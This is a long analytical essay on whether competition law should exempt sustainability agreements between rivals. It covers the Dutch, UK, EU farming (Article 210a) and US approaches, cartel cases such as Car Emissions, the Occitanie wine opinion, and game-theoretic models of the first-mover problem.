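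In June 2022, the ACM allowed Shell and TotalEnergies to work together on storing carbon dioxide in empty gas fields under the North Sea. The companies planned to sell storage jointly and set its price, which would normally be a serious restriction. But the joint sales covered only the first 20% of a new pipeline's capacity, and the ACM's decision depended largely on accepting that they were indispensable to getting the project started. The customers, industrial emitters that needed somewhere to store their carbon dioxide, also stood to gain from the project themselves.

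Under the 2023 policy rule, the ACM informally cleared a plan by a group of businesses to make their supply chains more sustainable. An agreement like this hardly needs an exemption, because each business was responsible for its own supply chain, was free to do more than the others, and exchanged no sensitive information such as customer data.

The CMA gave its first informal opinion under the green guidance in December 2023, to the Fairtrade Foundation, a charity that licenses the Fairtrade label in the UK. The charity had proposed that supermarkets commit to buying more Fairtrade goods on longer contracts. In 2024 the CMA gave another informal opinion to the environmental charity WWF-UK, which wanted supermarkets to encourage their suppliers to adopt science-based emissions targets. The CMA opposed neither plan, but neither involved a large, measured price rise that could be justified only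 by benefits to non-buyers.

The CMA has published only a handful of these opinions. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) calls them a useful roadmap for similar initiatives but advises firms to consult the CMA about any significant collaboration that could affect competition. Conventus Law calls the cases that the ACM assessed under its drafts "not very spectacular". Firms in Austria judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the statutory test, so an agreement that relies on it may never become public.

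The small number of cases has two plausible explanations. Most sustainability agreements may be lawful without a broad test, as the Kluwer Competition Law Blog suggested in its 2023 review of the Dutch record. Or firms with more ambitious plans may hold back because they doubt that a court would accept the test. The published cases cannot settle which explanation is right, because they do not include the agreements that firms abandoned. They do show that the broad test has had little practical effect so far.

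### Would the courts accept it?

The Superleague judgment, which requires a positive impact on all categories of users, came two months after the Dutch and UK authorities had settled their rules. A defender of the broad view could argue that cleaner air has a positive impact even on buyers who pay more for it than it is worth to them, but this argument is awkward because those buyers are worse off overall.

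UK courts no longer have to follow new judgments from the EU courts, but the UK Supreme Court took a similar position in *Sainsbury's v Mastercard* in 2020. It held that benefits to one group of consumers should not offset harm to another. The CMA replies that the retailers and cardholders in that case were essentially separate groups, whereas the people who benefit from a stable climate include the buyers who pay for it.

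This distinguishes the case but does not fully answer it. Buyers do belong to the larger group, yet most of the benefit goes to other people, and the CMA wants to count that part. The CMA seems aware of the risk, because it adds that it will not in any event prioritise action against climate agreements that follow its guidance. That reassures firms about CMA action, but a customer who paid a higher price could still sue.

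### Who pays for other people's benefits?

*Responsive competition law* lists the redistribution of wealth as one objection to giving socially responsible firms more room. In the version of the worked example that failed, the eight million buyers who live elsewhere each lose €1.30 on average, even after counting use value and non-use value. Together they lose €10.4 million so that other people can breathe cleaner air.

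Supporters of the broad view reply that these buyers were helping to pollute the air and have no right to keep doing so for free. This is persuasive if they could have bought something else or can easily afford the price increase. It is less persuasive for heating fuel or basic food, because poor households spend a larger share of their income on these and have few alternatives. Firms that agree on a cleaner product have no duty to compensate those households. The CMA acknowledges this concern in its draft, explaining that the traditional test exists partly to avoid leaving groups of consumers worse off in pursuit of other public goals.

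Holmes answers the objection that competition authorities have no mandate for such choices by arguing that elected governments adopted the treaties and that authorities would mostly be leaving private agreements alone, not making environmental policy.

### Why climate and not animal welfare or wages?

If benefits to strangers can justify higher prices, it is unclear where the list of benefits should end. Holmes has some sympathy with this worry but thinks that authorities should judge each issue on its merits, and that climate change is a threat of a different order from the rest. The CMA gives similar reasons for its exception, citing the size of the danger, the degree of public concern, the UK's binding commitments, and the risk of irreversible damage to the planet once the climate passes certain tipping points.

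The binding commitments are a more convincing reason than the size of the danger, because any one agreement removes only a tiny part of that danger. Through those commitments, elected governments have already decided that emissions must fall, so firms that agree to cut emissions are not choosing the goal for themselves. The CMA weakened the link between its rule and this justification when it removed the targets from its definition of a climate agreement.

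Buyers also share in the benefits of a stable climate, if only slightly, and carbon prices offer a common way to value those benefits. Better treatment of chickens does not improve a shopper's own circumstances in the same way. Holmes accepts that buyers' willingness to pay may be the best available measure of animal welfare. The ACM used this measure when it assessed, and rejected, a Dutch agreement on chicken farming. For climate change, Holmes would also count long-term benefits to consumers and society that a survey of today's shoppers may miss.

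Low wages are harder to distinguish from environmental harm. The argument that buyers cause the harm applies to cheap shirts as well as dirty fuel, and Holmes's list of costs that buyers do not bear includes underpaid workers. The Dutch drafts, the Austrian statute and the UK exception all leave wages out, so their distinction must have a basis other than buyers' responsibility. Public targets and carbon prices provide a practical reason for the distinction, but they do not show that workers' incomes matter less than carbon emissions.

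Some wage agreements can avoid the fair-share test because they do not appreciably restrict competition. In March 2023, according to Galli and Santoni, the Belgian competition authority approved a plan to identify and close the gap between actual and living wages in the banana trade. It assessed the plan as a voluntary standard and found no significant effect on competition. An industry-wide wage agreement that raised prices substantially could not avoid the test this way. Its parties would have to show that buyers themselves valued the workers' gain enough to offset the price increase.

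## The view that rivals should not be exempted for public benefits at all

Some economists would leave public goods such as clean air to legislation. They doubt that competitors who agree on a green goal will deliver much of it, and they think a government should write any common rule an industry needs.

Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Leonard Treuren make this case in *Green antitrust* (2021). They accept that genuine sustainability agreements may occasionally occur, but do not think this justifies relaxing the general rules. In their view, doing so would invite companies to pass off collusion as environmental policy, overburden competition authorities and give governments an excuse not to regulate. They also argue, partly from economic models, that firms make more effort on sustainability when they compete.

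The EU cannot fully adopt this position without changing its treaty, because any agreement that meets the four conditions of Article 101(3) is lawful. Slides published by the Association of Competition Economics, which draw on Schinkel's work, therefore make the milder recommendation that authorities stay "tough", demand full compensation for consumers and work out what counts as a less restrictive alternative. The European Commission already does roughly this. US law comes much closer to refusing such exemptions altogether.

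### Why firms would choose the cheapest benefits

Competitors who are allowed to coordinate have an incentive to offer the smallest benefit that will pass the test and take the largest price rise they can get. Schinkel and Treuren argue in an article for the competition policy website ProMarket that a more generous test makes this worse, because the more benefits an authority counts, the less improvement it can demand for a given price rise.

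In the worked example, if all the buyers live in the affected area, the agreement causes €30 million of harm and brings benefits of €37 million to buyers, or €117 million to everyone. Suppose the firms scale back the improvement, so that every benefit shrinks in proportion, but still raise the price by the original amount. If buyers must be fully compensated, the firms must deliver about 81% of the original improvement. If benefits to everyone count, 26% is enough, and buyers pay €30 million for benefits worth about €9.5 million to them.

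The indispensability condition should prevent this, since a smaller improvement should need a smaller price rise. But an authority can apply that condition only if it knows what the improvement costs, and the firms know this far better. According to slides published by CEPR (2022), a network of economists, counting benefits outside the market also weakens an authority's bargaining position when it asks for more.

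So far this is mainly an argument against the broad test. It also applies, less strongly, to full compensation, which would still let the firms drop nearly a fifth of the improvement, while a law could require all of it.

Schinkel and Treuren cite two Dutch proposals as examples of meagre benefits. Under the National Energy Agreement of 2013, electricity producers promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions but refused to withdraw their unused permits from the EU's emissions trading system, so other companies could have used those permits to emit the same amount. Under the "Chicken of Tomorrow" plan of 2015, poultry farmers would have given slightly more space to factory chickens, but only to the 30% bred for Dutch consumption. Both plans would have raised prices substantially.

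The ACM rejected both agreements, so the cases show that firms propose weak ones but also that an authority can recognise them. Schinkel and Treuren worry that a more lenient authority would find it harder to refuse the next weak agreement.

### Why an agreement may delay regulation

A government under pressure to act can point to an industry agreement as evidence that companies are already dealing with the problem. If the competition authority blocks the agreement, the government can blame the authority. Schinkel and Treuren report that critics portrayed the ACM as an obstacle to environmental protection and animal welfare after its two Dutch decisions.

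That is weak evidence of delay, because it includes no example of a law that the Dutch government would otherwise have passed. The argument is still plausible, since an agreement makes passing a law somewhat less urgent without providing what the law would. A law binds firms that would rather not take part, and inspectors can enforce it, whereas companies can leave an agreement when it becomes expensive.

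### Three cartels with a green connection

Competition enforcement can itself benefit the environment. *Antitrust's Environmental Footprint* (Marco Colino, 2024) gives the examples of punishing companies that collude to keep sustainable goods from consumers or to hold back green innovation. The European Commission has fined three cartels that involved environmental cooperation or environmental rules.

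| Case | Period | Fines | Participant that reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Detergents (2011) | January 2002 to March 2005 | €315.2 million | Henkel |
| Car Emissions (2021) | June 2009 to October 2014 | €875.2 million | Daimler |
| End-of-life vehicles (2025) | May 2002 to September 2017 | About €458 million, plus £77.7 million in the UK | Mercedes-Benz |

*Consumer Detergents* is the clearest example of a green initiative leading to collusion. Detergent makers were working through their trade association to limit the dosage and weight of washing powder and its packaging. The programme did not require them to discuss prices, but talks held under it led to collusion between Henkel, Procter & Gamble and Unilever, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 13 kwietnia 2011 r* (2011), the Polish text of its summary of the decision.

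The three companies agreed not to use the programme to gain an advantage over one another, and to keep market shares unchanged. They kept prices the same when they made packs lighter or smaller, and in some cases when packs did fewer washes. A pack that still costs €10 but does 18 washes instead of 20 costs 11% more per wash. The companies also restricted promotions, and in late 2004 they agreed on an open price increase, which the market leader was to introduce first.

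The green programme may still have worked. The trade association, A.I.S.E., credits its voluntary initiatives with halving the average dose of detergent over 20 years. The association has an interest in that conclusion, but nothing in the cartel decision contradicts it. The companies could have made washing powder more compact without agreeing on prices, and the European Commission stressed that they colluded on their own initiative and at their own risk.

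**Car Emissions** also began with legitimate cooperation. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. They agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills, and exchanged information about expected consumption. A car with a small tank must use AdBlue sparingly or be refilled more often. The European Commission found that for over five years the companies avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

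The Commission did not determine whether the cars met or exceeded the legal emission standards, so its decision does not show how much extra pollution the collusion caused. It also dropped a related allegation about particle filters in petrol cars for lack of evidence. The carmakers argued, according to CarExpert, that they had wanted to make refilling convenient for customers. BMW called the case "uncharted territory for antitrust law". The Commission partly accepted BMW's point and reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

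**The end-of-life vehicle cartel** concerned the recycling of scrap cars. EU law requires carmakers to take back worthless scrap cars free of charge, to make new cars recyclable to a minimum standard and to tell consumers about this. According to Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million*, 16 manufacturers and the European carmakers' association, ACEA, agreed not to pay dismantlers for processing scrap cars and not to advertise how recyclable their cars were or how much recycled material the cars contained.

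The CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025) describes how they did this in more detail. In minutes from May 2002, the carmakers described recycling as "no competitive issue". In a note from around then, they were advised not to exceed the legal targets of 85% for recyclability and 95% for recoverability, so that lawmakers would not revise the targets. Any producer with higher figures was to recalculate them. In 2007 the carmakers recorded their position in the "ELV Charta", and for years afterwards they challenged rivals whose advertisements departed from it. In 2010 they considered asking ACEA to approve the document formally, but decided against it because of possible antitrust problems.

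A Ford employee gave the CMA a more innocent explanation, that advertising a high recyclability figure could mislead customers because in theory every car is 99% to 100% recyclable. This may explain some of the reluctance to advertise, but it doesn't explain the advice to recalculate figures so that the targets would stay low, or the silence about recycled materials. Renault obtained an exception so that it could keep advertising recycled materials, which suggests that at least one carmaker expected them to attract buyers.

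The case supports Schinkel and Treuren's claim that firms may collude to avoid competing on sustainability, but it does not show how much recycling the collusion prevented. The CMA treated the conduct as a restriction by object and made no finding about its effects on competition or customers (*Car industry settles competition law case*).

### What the cartel record cannot show

None of the three cartels depended on an exemption for public benefits. Their members fixed prices, limited technical development or suppressed information, and neither full compensation nor the broad test would have made that lawful. A ban on green exemptions would therefore not have stopped them. It might have helped indirectly by discouraging competitors from meeting, but it would then have discouraged useful meetings too.

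Each case also began with a participant that reported the cartel and escaped a fine, so similar cartels may have gone undetected because nobody confessed. Agreements that improve products without harming competition need no approval and give authorities no grounds for a fine. The number of fines therefore cannot show what proportion of green cooperation turns into collusion.

Car Emissions left a rare record of the lawful part. In a letter to the carmakers, published as the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), the Commission's competition department listed cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further:

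- developing software to control the dose of AdBlue
- standardising the opening through which drivers refill the tank
- discussing quality standards for AdBlue
- setting minimum quality requirements for parts
- preparing a common position on future emissions legislation

Its reasons were that a standard opening let drivers use any bottle or pump, and that each company could still set stricter requirements for parts than the joint minimum. The tank-size agreement differed because it limited what the companies would offer their customers. The same companies cooperated in both ways, on the same technology and over the same years, so an authority could not have distinguished the two kinds of cooperation by a green purpose alone.

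### US law and the engineers' safety defence

The main US ban on anticompetitive agreements, section 1 of the Sherman Act, has no counterpart to Article 101(3). Under the "rule of reason", courts judge most agreements by whether they promote or suppress competition on balance. Firms can defend a restriction by showing, for example, that it helps them offer a better product, but not by arguing that less competition would be good for the public.

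The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited competitive bidding, and engineers could not discuss fees until a client had chosen them on reputation and qualifications. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, inferior work and endanger public safety.

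The Court upheld a lower court's decision against the ban on bidding. It rejected a defence that rested on competition itself being harmful, so it did not have to decide whether low bids led to unsafe buildings. Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, and the society would have to ask Congress for any exception engineering needed.

This view makes it a legal rule that public goods are a matter for legislation. Courts then don't have to weigh lives against prices, and companies can't use an argument that almost any industry could make. The drawback is that a court must reject a safety defence even if it is true.

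The rule does not prohibit all cooperation on safety. The engineers had suppressed price competition, but a technical standard that helps buyers compare products and leaves sellers free to compete on price can survive the rule of reason. An agreement whose benefits depend on customers having fewer choices or paying more is much harder to defend, and US courts have not treated environmental harm as a harm that antitrust law exists to prevent.

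### Climate alliances under antitrust pressure

From 2021, many banks, insurers and investors joined alliances whose members pledged to bring their business into line with net-zero emissions by 2050. Republican state officials argued that these competitors were agreeing to withhold money or insurance from fossil fuel companies. *Antitrust and Sustainability*, a Biden-era study by the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment and the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, describes financial institutions as criticized by both progressives and conservatives, and considers how legitimate the "weaponized" antitrust claims against them are.

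The insurers' alliance broke up first. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk, and others followed after 23 state attorneys general wrote to the members that May. The alliance closed in April 2024. The six largest US banks left the banking alliance between December 2024 and January 2025, and it ceased operations in October 2025. The asset managers' alliance suspended its activities in January 2025, days after BlackRock left.

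These departures do not show that the alliances were illegal. Members also faced political hostility and the threat of losing business from Republican-led states, so it is hard to say how much antitrust law contributed to them. But a company deciding whether to stay had to consider the cost of a lawsuit as well as its chance of losing.

One dispute did reach court in November 2024, when Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which all held shares in competing coal producers. The states alleged that the three had used their influence, partly through climate alliances, to reduce coal output and raise prices. In May 2025, the federal antitrust agencies filed a statement supporting the states' reading of the law. That August, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a few of the claims but allowed most to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true,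 so the ruling did not decide whether the firms had conspired.

If the allegations are right, the defendants' conduct resembles an ordinary cartel with a climate justification. Under *Professional Engineers*, they would then find it hard to defend themselves by arguing that burning less coal benefits the public. They would have to show that they did not agree to reduce output, or that their conduct did not harm competition.

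### When there is no legislation

However, the law that companies are supposed to wait for may never be passed. An essay published by Centro Competencia accepts that regulation is often the first choice, but notes that it is slow, applies only within one jurisdiction, and is sometimes absent because governments lack the will to act or cannot agree. The essay argues that with a proper global carbon price, competition policy would probably have only a small role.

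The hardest objection for Schinkel and Treuren to answer is that governments have limited control over production abroad. A European government cannot send inspectors to a cotton farm in another country, and import rules on foreign farming practices are difficult to negotiate and enforce. Clothing companies can set requirements for those practices in their cotton contracts, but if only one company does so, its rivals can keep buying cheaper cotton.

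Slow lawmaking is a weaker reason for an exemption because delays can have different causes. A parliament may not have found time for a measure that most of its members support, or it may have considered and rejected it. An industry agreement would fill a gap in the first case but overrule elected politicians in the second. This is less of a problem when firms agree only to follow binding rules that lawmakers have adopted but a state has failed to enforce.

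Where legislation is missing, companies would not necessarily supply what it lacks. Schinkel and Treuren's objection is about companies' incentives, which do not improve when a government fails to act. They suggest that companies with a good proposal should lobby for a law that binds the whole industry. In its letter to the carmakers, the Commission confirmed that competitors may prepare a joint position on legislation, provided they do not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market. But the recycling cartel is a reason not to rely on lobbying either, because those carmakers were trying to keep the legal targets from rising.

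## The view that some agreements need no consumer test: Article 210a for farming

EU law already exempts one group of farming agreements from the ban in Article 101(1) without requiring that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. The exemption is in Article 210a of Regulation 1308/2013, the EU's main law on agricultural markets. It applies to farmers who agree on a sustainability standard higher than the law requires, provided the agreement restricts competition only as far as is indispensable for reaching that standard.

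Article 210a goes further than the broad test. If it applied to the worked example, nobody would have to compare the €30 million of harm to buyers with anything.

The EU could adopt this rule without changing its treaty because competition law applies to farming only through the laws of the common agricultural policy, as the law firm White & Case explains in *New guidelines cooperation agri-food sector show more pragmatic approach*. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added Article 210a to those laws in 2021. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *New EU Antitrust Regime for Agricultural Cooperation* (2023) calls it "radically different, and arguably better" than the Commission's general approach.

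### Who can use it, and for what

At least one party to the agreement must produce agricultural products. Farmers can agree among themselves or with firms at other stages of the food chain, such as dairies, wholesalers and supermarkets. Supermarkets that agree only with one another must rely on the ordinary exception in Article 101(3).

The 2021 text covered three groups of goals. The first was environmental and included climate action, less food waste, and the protection of water, soil and biodiversity. The second was reducing pesticide use or the danger of antimicrobial resistance, and the third was improving animal health and welfare. Higher farm incomes were not on the list, so farmers could raise their prices to reach a standard but not as the purpose of the agreement.

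The standard must be higher than EU or national law requires, but the regulation does not specify by how much. BEUC (2023) asked for guidance on this when the Commission consulted on its draft guidelines. It also warned that a loose reading could allow agreements that prevent or delay stricter binding standards, a concern it shares with Schinkel and Treuren.

### The indispensability test

Because Article 210a has no fair-share condition, most of the assessment concerns indispensability. The European Commission explained the test in guidelines of December 2023, published in French as *Lignes directrices de la Commission sur l’exclusion de l’article 101* (2023). In an invented example of the reasoning, dairy farmers want to keep their cows outdoors for longer than the law requires, which adds 4 cents to the cost of a litre of milk.

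1. The farmers identify what stops them from reaching the standard individually. If each of them could recover the 4 cents by selling pasture milk under their own label, they would not need an agreement. They may need one if dairies would simply switch to cheaper milk.
2. They choose a type of agreement that deals with this obstacle. A joint label may be enough if shoppers would pay more but cannot recognise pasture milk. If shoppers would not pay more, the farmers may need an agreement on price, or a commitment by dairies to buy a certain quantity.
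3. They look for the least restrictive version that would work. A premium of 4 cents on top of whatever price each farmer negotiates leaves more competition than a fixed price per litre.
4. They limit the size and duration of the restriction. A premium of 10 cents would be hard to justify when the extra cost is 4 cents, and the premium should end when the farmers no longer need it.

This resembles the test under Article 101(3), with one large difference. There, a restriction must be indispensable to benefits that consumers will share, whereas Article 210a requires it to be indispensable to a standard the farmers have chosen themselves. If they choose a standard that costs 12 cents a litre, they can justify a premium three times as large, even if the standard barely improves the cows' welfare.

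BEUC wanted the Commission to interpret indispensability in the same way under both rules. In an earlier paper, BEUC (2022) called the condition key to ensuring that a restriction's benefits outweigh its harm, and warned against giving producers and other firms a "blank cheque". Although indispensability can prevent farmers from charging 10 cents for an improvement that costs 4, it cannot by itself ensure that the benefits outweigh the harm, because it doesn't test whether the improvement is worth 4 cents to anyone.

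### The power to intervene afterwards

Farmers do not need permission before they start. They can ask the Commission for an opinion, which it must give within four months of receiving a complete request. Under the regulation's current text (Council of the EU, 2026), if the Commission later finds that the agreement no longer meets the conditions, it must declare that Article 101(1) will apply to the agreement in future. It can also change an opinion, in particular if the farmers gave it inaccurate information.

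National competition authorities have a separate power to stop an agreement or demand changes to it. Italy's authority, the AGCM, explains in *Sustainability agreements in agriculture under Article 210a(7) of EU Regulation 1308/2013* that it can act if there is a risk that the agreement will exclude competition, a ground that resembles the fourth condition of Article 101(3). It can also act if the agreement undermines the treaty's objectives for farm policy, which include a fair standard of living for farmers and reasonable prices for consumers.

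Consumers therefore have some protection, but it comes late. According to a Greek text published by GEOTEE, the Geotechnical Chamber of Greece, authorities can intervene if an agreement leads to excessive consumer prices or removes a product for which there is substantial demand. A price can be well above what the benefits are worth to buyers without being excessive in this sense. Authorities also have to find the problem and act, whereas under Article 101(3) the firms have to prove that consumers are no worse off.

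### Why farmers get special treatment

Supporters argue that farmers have little bargaining power. Many farms sell to a few processors and supermarket chains, and their produce often spoils quickly. A farmer who asks for a higher price to cover the cost of greener methods can easily lose the sale to a neighbour. The European Parliament's *Strengthening of the position of farmers in the food supply chain* (2026) notes that farmers may find it hard even to request a written contract, because they fear commercial retaliation from buyers.

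The Parliament adds that farmers have faced higher energy costs while continuing to make production more sustainable, and that many shoppers have switched to cheaper food. It also complains that the market does not always reward the high standards of European livestock farming. On this view, an agreement lets farmers recover costs that society wants them to bear but that few customers will choose to pay.

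Farmers have a better argument for coordination than most industries because of their buyers' bargaining power. If a supermarket has been using its size to push the price it pays for milk below the competitive level, farmers who negotiate together may recover some of the supermarket's profit without raising the shelf price. Carmakers selling to individual households cannot make this argument, because a single household has no such power over prices.

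But Article 210a does not require farmers to show that their buyers are powerful, and large farming businesses can use it too. The argument also supports joint bargaining whether or not the farmers adopt a greener method. It explains why the law might tolerate higher farm prices, but it does not show that a particular standard is worth its cost.

### The Occitanie wine agreement

The European Commission issued its first opinion under Article 210a on 15 July 2025, according to its *Commission publishes its first opinion on the compatibility of a sustainability agreement* (2025). The opinion concerned wine from Occitanie in southern France, sold under the regional label Pays d'Oc. The producers had applied less than four months earlier, on 25 March, according to Vitisphere's *Pays d’Oc to set indicative prices*.

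Their plan was to publish indicative prices for bulk wine that meets either the organic standard or Haute Valeur Environnementale (HVE), a French certificate for environmentally friendly farming. Ordinarily, joint price recommendations by competitors are very risky under Article 101, even if nobody has to follow them, because each seller learns what the others are likely to ask. The Commission accepted them here with several limits:

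- The prices cover the cost of sustainable production plus a margin of up to 20% of that cost, according to Slaughter and May's *EC issues first opinion on the compatibility of a sustainability agreement*.
- The prices are for information only, so buyers and sellers remain free to agree on something else.
- The arrangement lasts for two years, with separate prices each year for each standard and grape variety, as Mondaq's *French Wine Sustainability Agreement Approved* explains.

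The trade body Inter Oc announced in November 2025 that it had concluded two agreements, one for each standard. They cover the 2025 and 2026 harvests of six grape varieties, including Merlot and Chardonnay (Inter Oc, *Une première dans le secteur viticole*, 2025). The organic prices depend on whether a vineyard yields 45, 55 or 75 hectolitres per hectare, because a smaller harvest has to cover much the same costs.

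The agreement rewards growers for keeping standards they already meet. France was producing too much wine and inflation had made shoppers more careful, so there was concern that growers would give up their greener methods. Keeping those methods in use is a legitimate benefit if growers would otherwise have dropped them. But oversupply lowers the price of all wine, so part of the growers' difficulty had nothing to do with the environment.

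The pricing formula does not separate the two problems. Suppose a hectolitre of wine costs €80 to produce by ordinary methods and €110 by organic ones, and ordinary wine sells for €70. A premium of €30 would make organic farming as attractive as ordinary farming, since growers would lose €10 either way. The formula allows an indicative price of up to €132, which would also restore their profit. A supporter could reply that growers who lose money on both kinds of wine will eventually stop making either.

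It is unclear whether the guideline prices will have much effect. Vinetur's *Pays d'Oc Sets Bulk Wine Price Guidelines Up to €185 per Hectoliter* quotes one organic grower, Marc Benin, who doubts that buyers will pay attention to arguments about yields and costs. Another grower thinks the guidelines could at least help prevent sales at extremely low prices. According to a June presentation published by INAO (2026), France's agency for quality labels, Inter Oc will monitor sales and prices and expects a clearer picture within months. If buyers ignore the guidelines, consumers will lose little, but the agreement will not protect organic farming.

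### The social goals added in 2026

In December 2024, the Commission proposed adding social goals to Article 210a as part of a package to strengthen farmers' position. The package followed widespread farmer protests, according to Adams in *EU introduces legislation to improve farmers' position in supply chains*. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 560 votes to 75, and the Council approved it on 29 June. It entered into force as Regulation 2026/1739 on 18 August, as the Italian certification body CSQA reports in *Filiera agroalimentare, entra in vigore il nuovo Regolamento (UE) 2026/1739*.

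A sustainability standard can now also aim to:

- support the economic viability of small farms that rely mainly on family labour and have a standard output, a measure of the value of what a farm produces, of no more than €100,000
- attract and support young farmers
- improve working and safety conditions in farming or food processing

Farmers can ask for an opinion on an agreement with one of these goals only from August 2028. Until then, they have to judge for themselves whether it is lawful.

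The first of the new goals makes the indispensability test much weaker. When farmers agree to keep cows outdoors, an authority can compare the premium with the cost of doing so. When the goal is to keep small farms in business, almost any price increase directly serves it. Farmers still have to adopt a standard that exceeds legal requirements, but the regulation does not define what a standard for economic viability would contain. It could be a promise by dairies to pay small farms a minimum price, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price fixing.

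The goal of better working conditions is easier to defend, because an authority can check what protective equipment or shorter shifts cost. It also covers workers, whom the Dutch, Austrian and UK rules leave out.

### What the missing condition would have prevented

The Dutch "Chicken of Tomorrow" plan shows the difference the fair-share test makes. Under Article 210a, the ACM could not have rejected the plan merely because consumers valued the improvement at less than it would cost them. The plan pursued animal welfare and went beyond the legal minimum, so the ACM would only have had to decide whether farmers and supermarkets needed to restrict competition to carry it out.

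Consumers' unwillingness to pay counts against an agreement under Article 101(3), because it suggests that the non-use value is low, but it helps farmers under Article 210a, because it explains why they cannot reach the standard individually. The Occitanie growers relied partly on this argument. According to Jones Day's *EU Commission Approves French Winemakers’ Sustainable Cooperation Agreement*, the initiative was a response to price-sensitive consumers who did not know what sustainable wine costs to produce. Better information might change these consumers' minds, but if they know the cost and still prefer cheaper wine, the agreement works by overriding their choice.

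Article 210a also does not ensure that farmers receive all the extra money consumers pay. If farmers agree on a premium of 10 cents and each supermarket adds its usual 40% to what it pays, the shopper pays 14 cents more and the supermarket keeps 4 cents. Under the indispensability test, supermarkets could not agree on that markup, but each could still apply it independently. Competition between supermarkets may reduce the markup, but by less if they all face the same cost increase.

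INAO's presentation offers a partial reply, which is that producers must take part in these agreements and this gives them more weight in negotiations. This is plausible when a large group of growers leads the agreement, as in Occitanie, but less so when three supermarket chains write the terms and a single farm signs them, which is enough to meet the requirement.

Dropping the fair-share test makes the rule easier to use. The Commission could answer the winegrowers in under four months partly because nobody had to estimate what cleaner soil was worth to wine drinkers. The rule also avoids BEUC's objection that companies lack the legitimacy to make one group pay for another's benefit, because elected legislators decided that consumers could be asked to pay for greener farming. But the legislators left farmers and their buyers to decide how much, and an authority that finds the price excessive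 can change the agreement only for the future.

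## Does competition stop firms from acting alone?

Most arguments for exempting sustainability agreements, including the one for farmers, assume that a firm which improves on its own will lose money to rivals that do not. If that is wrong, the agreement is not indispensable and fails under Article 101(3). This first-mover disadvantage occurs only under certain conditions, which vary by industry. In some industries, competition makes firms improve.

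### The first mover's problem as a game

Suppose two coffee roasters, A and B, sell similar coffee. Each can keep buying ordinary beans or switch to more expensive beans from farms that do not clear forest. The table gives invented annual profits in € million, with A's profit first.

| | B buys ordinary beans | B buys forest-friendly beans |
|---|---|---|
| A buys ordinary beans | 10, 10 | 14, 5 |
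| A buys forest-friendly beans | 5, 14 | 11, 11 |

If B stays with ordinary beans, A earns 10 by doing the same and 5 by switching. If B switches, A earns 14 by staying and 11 by switching. A therefore earns more with ordinary beans whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both stay and earn 10. Under a binding agreement to switch, each would earn 11, perhaps because campaigners would call off a boycott of coffee.

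The game takes this form only if buyers will not pay the extra cost, rivals do not follow and no law is coming. If B would copy A within a few months, A's loss would be brief. If a law were going to require forest-friendly beans in two years, A would gain by signing up the best farms early.

The roasters must also gain from switching together. If switching together earned them 9 each instead of 11, neither would want the agreement. *Ticking the boxes on a green self-assessment, and the risk of greenwashing*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, points out that where buyers will pay little or nothing extra, a first mover is at a disadvantage, but it is also unclear what the firms would gain by moving together. An authority may therefore reasonably suspect that they want the price increase.

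If many buyers care about forests and will change brands over them, the profits might look like this:

| | B buys ordinary beans | B buys forest-friendly beans |
|---|---|---|
| A buys ordinary beans | 10, 10 | 5, 14 |
| A buys forest-friendly beans | 14, 5 | 8, 8 |

Now each roaster switches to the more expensive beans regardless of what the other does. Each earns 8, because both pay more for beans and neither gains customers from the other. They would earn more by agreeing to stay with ordinary beans, much as the German carmakers agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust.

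An authority has to find out which of these games an industry is playing. Schinkel (2023) suggests asking whether the agreement would move the industry to a greener outcome, and whether the industry would still need the agreement to stay there. In the first table, the industry would still need it, since each roaster would go back to ordinary beans as soon as the agreement ended.

### If buyers will pay for a greener product

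Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, study two firms that first invest in sustainability and then decide how much to sell. The price firm 1 can charge is

p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

where a is the basic level of demand, v₁ is how sustainable the firm's product is, and q₁ and q₂ are the quantities the two firms sell. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more similar the products are. Each unit of sustainability raises what buyers will pay by one unit. Reaching level v costs rv²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

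The firms may agree on sustainability, on output, on both or on neither. The table applies Schinkel and Spiegel's formulas to a case with γ = 0.5 and r = 2, with the result under full competition set to 100. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay.

| What the firms agree on | Investment in sustainability | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
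| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Sustainability | 70 | 88 |
| Output | 123 | 76 |
| Both | 74 | 62 |
| Sustainability, with full compensation of buyers | 100 | 100 |
| Output, with full compensation of buyers | 94 | 100 |

Firms invest in sustainability partly to take customers from rivals. If they agree on sustainability, they lose that reason and invest less, because one firm's gain is the other's loss. Firms that agree only on output invest more, because the one with the more sustainable product gets to sell more under the joint plan, and they no longer compete away the profit from their improvements.

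This is awkward for current policy, because authorities are open to joint sustainability standards but treat limits on output as a serious offence. Full compensation does not make the standards effective either. It stops the firms from investing less than they would have without an agreement, but gives them no reason to invest more.

This does not mean that authorities should permit output cartels. In the model, buyers gain from an output cartel only if the products are close substitutes (γ above about 0.56) and investment is cheap. A follow-up paper, *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, finds that the output agreements that benefit consumers are unprofitable, so firms will not form them.

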